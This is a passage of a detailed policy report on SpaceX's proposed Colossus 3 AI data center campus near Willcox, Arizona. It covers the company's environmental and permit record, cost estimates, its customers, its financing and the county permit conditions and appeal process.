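The third point implies that some turbines had been running without those controls. The permit for the permanent plant has held up so far, with Mississippi's permit board affirming it after a two-day hearing in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

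### Building without stormwater permits

SpaceX has less of an excuse for how it started construction in Southaven. Its subsidiary applied this year for permits to build there, including on the site of a planned $20 billion data center. At a meeting in July, the regulator learned that crews had already disturbed about 30 acres. Inspectors visited the next day and found unprotected storm drains, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). One property also lacked protection against dust. Work at the other seemed to have begun around the start of the year, although its last stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

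The regulator can fine the company up to $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, equal to 244 days of maximum fines at one property or 122 days at each of two. The company says it is cooperating and wants to settle both cases in a single order.

Such fines are too small to change how SpaceX builds. Its AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, or more than $25,000 every half minute. A regulator that could stop work for a week would have far more influence.

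Ken Gillingham, a Yale environmental economist who studies data centers, told The Phoenix Focal that SpaceX has a reputation for "not being the most environmentally oriented" of the large data center companies. He said it had used diesel generators at some sites and mentioned claims that it hadn't taken environmental protections seriously. His account of the company's reputation is fair, but the inspectors' findings are stronger evidence because they describe specific violations at individual sites.

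Mississippi Today reported in October that SpaceX, facing lawsuits, had offered to buy homes near its Southaven data centers. The offer is a useful precedent for the attorney general's question about whether buyouts could happen near Willcox.

### Failures inside the buildings

Building quickly also caused problems for SpaceX itself. The Tennessee and Mississippi sites ran for months with no backup cooling or power, according to a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) of reporting by Grace Kay of The Information. SpaceX later replaced several leaders of its data center construction team with executives from its rocket and satellite businesses. Wayt and Pau had also reported reliability problems in *xAI’s Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs*.

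Colossus 1 was hard to use as one machine with the newer sites because it mixed chip generations and had slow connections to those sites, which were more than 10 miles away. SpaceX then rented it to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as Asianet Newsable reported. The rental has been very profitable.

The new managers may well do better, since rocket engineers are used to planning for equipment failures. A more careful approach would probably take longer and cost more.

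### Promises on water, jobs and taxes

SpaceX's record on its other promises around Memphis is much less clear. In 2025 xAI pledged to build an $80 million plant to treat city wastewater for cooling, to reduce its use of the aquifer that supplies the city. SpaceX's July update covers the turbines and noise but not the water plant, hiring or taxes. The update was about power, so these omissions prove little about whether the company kept its other promises.

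Cochise County could call Memphis officials, who should know whether the plant is running and how much water it has delivered, and tax collectors, who should know what SpaceX has paid. SpaceX's payments in Mississippi would be a poor guide to what it would owe in Arizona, because state and local officials in Mississippi agreed to tax breaks.

### What carries over to Arizona

The air pollution record matters less for a campus that buys its power from the grid, as long as that power arrives on time. If SpaceX builds as fast as it has before, it could finish the first computing building well before the utilities install large transformers. xAI faced the same gap in Memphis and Southaven and used turbines for power at both sites.

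That is when SpaceX's promise of "no gas plant" would be tested. To be useful, the promise would also have to rule out rented turbines on trailers, since someone could argue that they are not a plant.

The stormwater violations are more directly relevant to the Arizona project, because SpaceX would need the same kind of permit there and would clear far more than 30 acres. Dust control would matter more beside a dry lakebed than it did in Southaven. So far SpaceX has applied to Cochise County before building, which is better than what it did in Mississippi.

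A lack of backup systems would mainly hurt SpaceX and its customers. It could also affect the grid, because a building that loses its cooling has to cut its power use quickly. The planned batteries would help in a power failure, but not if a pump broke.

SpaceX should have less trouble connecting the Arizona buildings than it had with Colossus 1, since all nine would be on one site. The buildings could still have different generations of chips, because SpaceX would open them over several years.

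### How much larger it would be

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power in September, which made it the largest AI data center in operation. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while the 6 gigawatts for Colossus 3 is the draw from the grid, which also includes fans, pumps and electrical losses.

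If those take a sixth of the power, the finished campus would have about 5 gigawatts of IT power, a little over five times as much as Colossus 2. The first phase, a quarter of the project, would have about 1.25 gigawatts. That would exceed the current record, though rivals may have set a higher one by then.

### What $50 billion would buy

SpaceX's $50 billion estimate comes to about $8.3 billion per gigawatt for the whole campus. Project Jupiter in New Mexico would have 2.5 gigawatts and draw on $165 billion if its developers meet their targets (Gioino, 2026, *New Mexico is in a historic drought*). That is $66 billion per gigawatt, about eight times as much.

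SpaceX builds data centers cheaply. An early draft of its prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the usual cost, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the figure before filing publicly. Morningstar concluded that Anthropic's rent could repay the cost in under a month, but the figure almost certainly leaves out the chips themselves, which usually cost about 10 times as much.

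| Basis | Per gigawatt | For 6 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| First groups at Colossus 2, presumably without chips | $2.7 billion | $16 billion |
| SpaceX's Arizona estimate | $8.3 billion | $50 billion |
| Usual industry cost, presumably without chips | About $11 billion | About $65 billion |
| Chips and servers alone | About $30 billion | About $180 billion |
| Project Jupiter | $66 billion | $396 billion |

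Since the $50 billion can't include chips for all 6 gigawatts, it may cover everything else. At Colossus 2 rates, SpaceX would spend about $16 billion on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, plus $3.6 billion on grid upgrades and perhaps $6 billion on batteries. The total is only about $26 billion, but proper backup systems and dry cooling for the desert could account for much of the rest.

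The $50 billion could instead be the cost of the first phase, including its chips. Chips for 1.5 gigawatts would cost about $45 billion, the buildings and their equipment about $4 billion, and the first grid upgrades $0.5 billion, for a total of about $49.5 billion.

SpaceX's other new campus, at Starbase, supports this reading. It would cost more than $24 billion and have a 750-megawatt power plant, which works out to about $32 billion per gigawatt. The Arizona campus would cost about $33 billion per gigawatt if the $50 billion covers the first 1.5 gigawatts. SpaceX announced both estimates on the same day and probably calculated them the same way.

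The match could be a coincidence, since the cost of chips is only a rough average. But if the estimate covers a single phase, SpaceX has not said publicly what the other three would cost. Either way, the finished and fully equipped campus would cost at least $200 billion. A commissioner could find out what the estimate covers on 9 December by asking how many gigawatts of chips the $50 billion includes.

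### Who would use the computers

SpaceX uses its data centers to train its own Grok models and rents out the remaining capacity. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Renting has since become the larger business. It brought in almost all of the AI unit's second-quarter revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

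Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the unit's revenue then nearly tripled in one quarter, from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion. The unit lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter and made its first profit in the third.

Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. That was about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue. Google's payments didn't begin until October.

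| Customer | Payment per month | Contract runs to | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion from December | 2029 | April and May 2027, under two agreements |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | About the end of March 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | 2029 | Probably 90 days after giving notice |

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, is the source for the Anthropic terms. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gives the Google terms, and *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) gives the payment from Reflection, a smaller AI developer. SpaceX tells investors that either side can generally end such contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

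If all three customers stay, they will pay SpaceX about $50 billion a year, but SpaceX can't count on most of that. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the deals SpaceX signed in the second quarter were worth about $80 billion over their full terms but included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The customers would have owed roughly that much before they could leave.

SpaceX wants to break ground in Arizona in April 2027, just as its two largest customers become free to leave. It could commit billions of dollars to the first phase without knowing who would rent it.

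SpaceX says it isn't worried. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The company's lawyers told federal regulators that it could "easily" rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. Events since then support them. In May, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, it had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. Musk says Google also wants more capacity, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

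Anthropic would also find it hard to leave in the spring, because its SpaceX contracts can end before the replacement capacity arrives. Its listed longer-term computing commitments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). So it will have more alternatives by 2028, about when the first Arizona buildings could be running at scale.

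### What could stop the later phases

A lack of power could stop the later phases even if SpaceX had unlimited money, because they probably need transmission lines that nobody has built. Money is the next constraint. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, seven times its operating income, so it depends on investors and lenders. The June stock offering was set to raise about $75 billion, a little more than one year of capital spending at this year's rate.

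Gerut reports that analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to grow from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. If those forecasts are right, SpaceX could afford to spend $40 billion a year on Colossus 3 for five years. But that much borrowing depends on lenders remaining willing to lend. Musk wrote this fall that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centers. SpaceX has an advantage over those companies because its connectivity business, which includes its Starlink satellite internet service, earned $2.37 billion in operating income last quarter.

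The campus would also compete with SpaceX's other projects. Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven in late October (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). That site already has a power plant under construction and customers nearby, so expanding there may be easier than starting a third phase near Willcox. Kay reported that by September SpaceX had also delayed starting construction on data centers outside the Memphis area, including in Texas.

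SpaceX has told investors that it expects to begin launching solar-powered computing satellites as early as 2028, and that it believes they will handle energy-intensive AI work at "far greater scale and efficiency" than data centers on the ground. Companies often miss such dates, and cooling chips in space is difficult. But if SpaceX is right, it would have little reason to finish the 6-gigawatt Willcox campus in the 2030s.

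Musk could make that decision almost alone, because he was due to hold about 82 percent of the shareholder votes after the June offering. He could keep building through a downturn that would make other companies stop, or move the money elsewhere after a single bad quarter.

If the county approves the campus, a reasonable guess is a 70 percent chance that the first phase will be running by the end of 2030 and a 25 percent chance that all four phases will be running by 2035. The first phase is fairly likely because computing is scarce, SpaceX builds quickly and 1.5 gigawatts looks achievable for the cooperatives. Completing all four is much less likely because the later phases need new power lines, several times more money and years of strong demand. Residents should therefore judge the campus mainly by what the first phase would bring, including a smaller share of the promised jobs and savings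 on bills.

Full build-out would be more likely if SpaceX prepaid the $3.1 billion for the later grid upgrades, because it would then lose money by stopping. A customer contract for the Arizona site that neither side could cancel for several years would be even better evidence that SpaceX will finish the campus.

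## Which promises the permit would make binding

The commission can turn some of SpaceX's promises into legal duties, though it can't make the company finish the campus. The 13 conditions that county planners proposed would bind SpaceX on groundwater, fire protection and wildlife surveys, and would stop each phase from connecting to the grid until the cooperatives had power for it. They would not bind it on electricity bills, jobs or taxes, which are the main reasons people support the campus. Those promises depend on contracts that SpaceX hasn't signed.

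### How planners scored the request

Planners use the ten points to decide whether to recommend a project and what conditions to attach, according to Cochise County's *Docket SU 22-12 (Silicon Ranch Solar)* (2022). A project can fall short on a point and still get their support. In the county's *Docket SU26-04 (Winchester III Solar)* (2026), for example, planners graded one point "Complies w/Conditions."

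Colossus 3 met six points, and two didn't apply. De Leon reports that Matthew Taylor, the county's planning manager, gave it partial scores on the other two, which cover the exceptions SpaceX wants from the county's building rules and the effects on neighbors.

The score for effects on neighbors is open to challenge. In a memo on appeals, Cochise County (2025) wrote that the commission may permit special uses "only when they can demonstrate that potentially negative off-site impacts have been mitigated." Taylor's memo concedes that nobody can fully mitigate the campus's dust and noise. The two statements are consistent if "mitigated" means reduced as far as is practical. But an opponent or the commission could read the word more strictly.

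The passing score for public input is harder to defend, because most of the comments opposed the campus. In a 2023 guest-lodging case, staff found that the request did not comply on public input. Cochise County (2023) quoted a zoning rule that treats "major public opposition" as a possible sign that the technical judgment of a project's compatibility missed something. Planners may have changed their method since then, but a commissioner could ask Taylor why this project passed on public input.

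The commission voted four to two, with one abstention, to refuse the guest lodging. When the applicant appealed, staff pointed out that none of the four commissioners who voted against it had given a reason. Any commissioner who votes against Colossus 3 should give a reason, because SpaceX could cite the lack of one in its own appeal.

### What the 13 conditions would do

Some of the conditions grant SpaceX's requests for taller structures, more land coverage and construction at any hour, except for blasting and pile driving. The others restrict the company. If the commission adopts the conditions, they become "legally enforceable requirements" of the permit, according to the county's project page, which De Leon quotes.

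The easiest conditions to enforce are the ones SpaceX must meet before it can take its next step:

- **Before any digging:** SpaceX surveys the site for wildlife.
- **Before the first building permit:** The county approves a fire and emergency plan, and the supervisors approve the development agreement.
- **Before the first batteries are switched on:** SpaceX has its own crew for electrical and battery fires.
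- **Before each phase:** Both cooperatives state in writing how much power is available and where the state approvals stand.
- **Before each phase connects to the grid:** The cooperatives confirm the supply.

The water limits would be harder to enforce because they would last as long as the campus does. SpaceX could not drill a well for the project anywhere in the Willcox basin, use groundwater for cooling, or use more than 15 acre-feet a year for routine purposes. The county would have to notice a breach and act on it. De Leon doesn't mention a water meter among the conditions, but the county's data center rules allow the commission to require one, along with regular reports. SpaceX says it supports a way of checking its water use, so it should not object. The commission could also limit construction water, which the cap on routine use doesn't appear to cover.

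Breaking a permit condition would probably count as a zoning violation. Zoneomics, a site that republishes zoning codes, reproduces the county's rule for variances (exceptions to zoning standards): "Failure to fulfill any condition shall be deemed a violation." Special use conditions presumably work the same way. Arizona law treats each day of a zoning violation as a separate offense, and the maximum fine for a company is probably $10,000 a day, which SpaceX could easily afford.

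A court order would matter much more. Arizona law lets a county, or a neighboring owner who suffers special damage, ask a judge to stop a violation. If SpaceX drilled a forbidden well and the county did nothing, a neighbor whose own well was failing could go to court.

### Where each promise would become binding

| SpaceX's promise | What would bind it | What a breach could lead to |
|---|---|---|
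| Enough power for each phase | The permit | The phase stays unconnected |
| No gas plant | Nothing directly, though a plant would probably need its own county approval | The county refuses approval, or treats an unapproved plant as a violation |
| Paying for grid upgrades | The electric service agreement, once signed | No power until SpaceX prepays |
| Lower household bills | The electric service agreement, if the parties include them | Whatever the agreement provides |
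| No wells, no groundwater for cooling, little routine water use | The permit | Daily fines or a court order |
| About 1,000 permanent jobs | Nothing yet; the development agreement could set a minimum | Nothing, unless the agreement sets a penalty |
| $30–100 million in property tax | Tax law, for whatever SpaceX turns out to owe; the development agreement could set a minimum | Nothing if the tax bill is simply smaller than forecast |
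| Emergency plan and fire crew | The permit | No building permits, or no batteries |
| Care for wildlife | The permit, for surveys, consultation with the state wildlife agency and public access to the viewing area | No digging, daily fines or a court order |

At her town hall, Mayes called for legally enforceable commitments (Krasean 2026, *AG Kris Mayes demands written promises from SpaceX over Willcox data*). The permit would make four of the nine promises in the table binding. It can't cover all nine because a county zoning board has no say over electricity rates.

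The commission could do more about the gas plant. AEPCO's turbines next door went through a county review in 2023, so a permanent plant for SpaceX probably would too. Turbines on trailers are a more likely problem, given what happened in Memphis and Southaven. The commission could address that by banning all generation on the site, temporary or permanent, except solar panels and the standby generators in the application.

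### Adding land without another vote

Under the conditions, staff could add land to the original 747 acres if the change didn't leave neighbors noticeably worse off. De Leon reports that the commission would acknowledge SpaceX's larger layout, and that a bigger site alone wouldn't be a material change. The county could handle the 206 acres for staging and parking under a separate permit.

This would be sensible for a small adjustment, such as an extra strip of land for a drainage pond, but the county's hearing notice didn't include about half of the land for the nine computing buildings. People who live near the added parcels could have read the notice and reasonably concluded that the buildings would be farther away. On 7 December, two days before the hearing, Davis reported that SpaceX wanted to nearly double the site.

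More land could also mean more construction. SpaceX would be allowed to cover up to half the site, so if that limit applied to the 397 acres of added parcels, it could cover almost 200 more acres with buildings and equipment. It might instead use the land to spread the same equipment out, which would make the campus quieter and safer. The permit should specify which of these it allows.

A neighbor could probably appeal a staff decision on added land to the county's board of adjustment, which hears disputes about how staff apply the zoning rules. But that right is little use to someone who doesn't know about the decision. The commission could require the county to mail a notice before adding any land, and require a new public hearing before SpaceX puts buildings or batteries on it. The cleanest solution would be for the commission to postpone the case and issue a new notice for all 1,351 acres.

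### A development agreement that comes after the permit

The commission isn't voting on the terms of the development agreement, which the supervisors would negotiate after the commission's vote. The county would still have leverage, because SpaceX couldn't get its first building permit without a signed agreement. The supervisors could hold out for good terms as SpaceX's April start date approached.

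Land clearing requires a different permit, so as De Leon describes the conditions, SpaceX could start grading hundreds of acres before it agrees with the county on who pays for roads and emergency services. Grading would bring the heaviest dust and some of the truck traffic. Requiring the agreement and the emergency plan before the land-clearing permit would fix this weakness, though it would make an April start less likely.

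Pima County offers a precedent for getting a developer's promises in writing late. Its supervisors approved a binding agreement with Beale, the developer of Project Blue, in December 2025. The vote was 3-2, and the agreement included $15 million in community investments, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Some of those terms were supposed to be in an agreement between Beale and the City of Tucson, until the city refused to annex the site (Scott, 2025, *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project*). The county's agreement suggests that a developer will sign one if it still needs local cooperation.

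A contract can also cover things that a permit can't. Under US Supreme Court decisions, a government can require an owner to give up land or money for a permit only if the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Money to repair damaged roads would pass that test, while higher teacher pay, which Mayes suggested, probably wouldn't. SpaceX could still agree to it voluntarily in a contract.

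### Who judges the power supply

The permit conditions state that the county isn't judging whether the grid can handle the load. Planners would leave that to two electric cooperatives, SSVEC and AEPCO. The cooperatives know far more about the grid than a volunteer board does, so it makes sense to rely on them, but they aren't neutral because they would earn a lot of money from SpaceX.

The county's data center rules seem to expect more before a vote. The supervisors adopted the rules on 7 April as Ordinance 26-09, according to the local radio station K101. The March version, in Cochise County's *Exhibit A* (2026), requires an applicant to show that adequate utility service is available "or will be provided," without "adversely impacting existing users." (The final rules may differ in places.)

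SpaceX can argue that the words "will be provided" cover a supply that arrives later, in phases. Opponents can answer that nobody has yet shown what would happen to existing users, and that a letter about available power might not address them. The commission could settle the matter by requiring the cooperatives to state in their letters, for each phase, how the connection would affect reliability and costs for their other customers.

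### Requests that planners left out

The conditions leave out the Arizona Game and Fish Department's advice on power lines and winter construction, and they postpone the Army's battery review until the building-permit stage. De Leon's account of the conditions also doesn't mention the farm-water offset that Willcox asked for.

The commission can add any of these itself, and most are connected closely enough to the campus to survive a legal challenge. A full ban on winter construction would cost SpaceX the most. Leaving out the water offset seems hard to justify, since it is the cheapest and would cost only a few thousand dollars a year if routine water use matches SpaceX's estimate.

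### What the commission could learn by waiting

Mayes wants the commission to wait for the state and federal reviews, and the supervisors answer that those reviews follow the permit. The county's own rules support a position between the two. Under the March version, an applicant for a special use must provide documents from the utility, a fire and emergency narrative if the site is outside a fire district, and a noise analysis if the county requests one, so that the county can evaluate the effects. The county can also ask for traffic, drainage and other studies. Because the rules treat these studies as part of the application, asking for them before the vote isn't putting "the cart before the horse," as the supervisors described Mayes' request.

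The supervisors are right about permits that depend on a final design. A state engineer can't approve a highway entrance until SpaceX knows where it will go, and building inspectors need finished plans. Waiting for all of these permits would delay the project and do little to help the commission judge whether the site is suitable.

But few of the later reviews would cover that question again. Christine McLachlan, the county's development director, wrote to the supervisors in April that Arizona has no state rules on where data centers can go, so local zoning is "the primary mechanism" for deciding where and how companies build them.

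| What the commission could wait for | Would it help decide whether to allow the campus here? | Can it happen before the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| A noise study of the fans and batteries | Yes | Yes, probably within a few months |
| The Army's assessment of radio interference | Yes | Yes, if SpaceX shares its layout and equipment list |
| A new hearing notice for the whole site | Yes | Yes, within weeks |
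| The cooperatives' technical study of the grid | Yes, especially for the later phases | Yes, but it could take much longer |
| An independent check of the traffic study | Somewhat | Yes |
| The signed electric service agreement | Somewhat, because it would show whether bills would fall | Yes, though SpaceX may not want to sign without a permit |
| The full emergency plan | Somewhat | Yes, but it could take up to a year |
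| Building permits and the development agreement | No | No |

Postponing the vote by two or three months, with a fixed date and a short list of studies, would be better than either the open-ended wait Mayes requested or a vote on 9 December. It would provide much of the benefit of a longer wait, because the commission would learn how loud the campus would be, whether the Army objected and exactly what land was involved. The delay would hurt SpaceX, since it would probably miss its April start and the legislature might act in the meantime. But a few months is short for a project whose last phase might not open until the 2030s.

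### What the county could still stop after approving

Supervisor Kathleen Gomez is right that other bodies could still stop the project after an approval, although the commission itself would have almost no part in it. The Corporation Commission could reject the electric service agreement, a state agency could refuse a permit, or the supervisors could decline to sign the development agreement. County staff could also withhold building permits until SpaceX met the conditions. But the county couldn't easily reverse its decision on the location a year later.

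Later rule changes become harder to apply to the project as it advances. Arizona courts generally protect a project from such changes once the owner has a building permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it. This protection is called a vested right. A special use permit alone probably gives SpaceX less protection, but state law lets counties guarantee a developer's right to build under an approved plan for several years. Residents can check the development agreement for such a guarantee.

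Arizona voters also passed a law in 2006 that often lets owners claim compensation when a new land-use law reduces the value of property they already own. Exceptions include laws that protect health and safety. At the end of November, SpaceX owned only about 33 acres of the site, with most of the rest under contract. Once it has bought the land and has a permit to build on it, its claim would be much larger, and the county would have more reason to hesitate before tightening its rules.

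The commission should put anything it considers essential in the permit now. It would be risky to approve the campus and plan to add stricter conditions if something went wrong.

### Removing a closed campus

De Leon reports that Gomez described full removal, which goes well beyond what the March version of the data center rules would require. Under that version, the county could declare a data center abandoned after it sat idle for a year, unless the owner was actively trying to reopen it or transfer it for another lawful use. The owner would have to clean up the site only after that declaration. The work "may include removal of unused or unsafe structures," and the county could let someone reuse the buildings.

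Reuse is a good outcome, but nine large computing halls in a rural valley would have few other uses, especially without SpaceX's power contract. An owner could also keep a mostly empty campus from counting as abandoned by running a small part of it.

The bigger problem is paying for the cleanup if the owner doesn't. Cochise County (2026) told commissioners in a March presentation that financial assurance, a bond or similar guarantee to cover that expense, is "not routine" for data centers. Cochise County (2023) proposed a stricter rule for solar farms, which would have to guarantee the full net cost of their removal. It is odd to ask less of a data center with thousands of batteries. Marana, by contrast, added decommissioning bonds to its data center rules in October.

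The rules allow a bond where features of a site make cleanup unusually risky or expensive, and Colossus 3 would qualify. Its 6,150 Megapacks would weigh about 246,000 tons, and if removing and recycling them cost $10 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the total would be $240 million. The bond could be smaller because SpaceX could sell some of the equipment. De Leon's accounts of the 13 conditions don't mention a bond.

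Without one, the prospect of removal is a weak reason to approve the campus early.

### The hearing and any appeal

As of 6 December, the commission hadn't voted. Its decision will be final unless someone appeals to the supervisors under Cochise County's *Zoning Ordinance 25-19* (2025). SpaceX can appeal, as can anyone "aggrieved in any manner by the decision" and the county's zoning inspector, if they think the commission made an error.

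If the commission votes on 9 December, the dates would be:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| File an appeal | 24 December |
| SpaceX accepts the conditions in writing, if the commission approves | 8 January 2027 |
| The supervisors hold a hearing on an appeal filed on the last day | 22 February 2027 |
| The supervisors decide that appeal | 24 March 2027 |

The permit becomes void if SpaceX misses the January deadline, so the company can see the final conditions before committing to them and appeal any it doesn't like.

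Someone who appeals has to explain in writing why the decision was wrong. If they bring new evidence, they also have to explain why the commission didn't see it. Opponents and SpaceX should therefore both give the commission their best evidence on 9 December.

The supervisors can uphold the decision, reverse it, change its conditions or send the case back once to the commission for more evidence. They must state their reasons. Someone who lost before the supervisors could probably go to court, but judges usually defer heavily to local zoning decisions.

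A refusal might delay SpaceX less than a long postponement. If SpaceX appealed a refusal promptly, the supervisors would rule by late March unless they sent the case back. If the commission postponed the vote, SpaceX might have no decision to appeal, which would give the company good reason to hand over the missing studies quickly.
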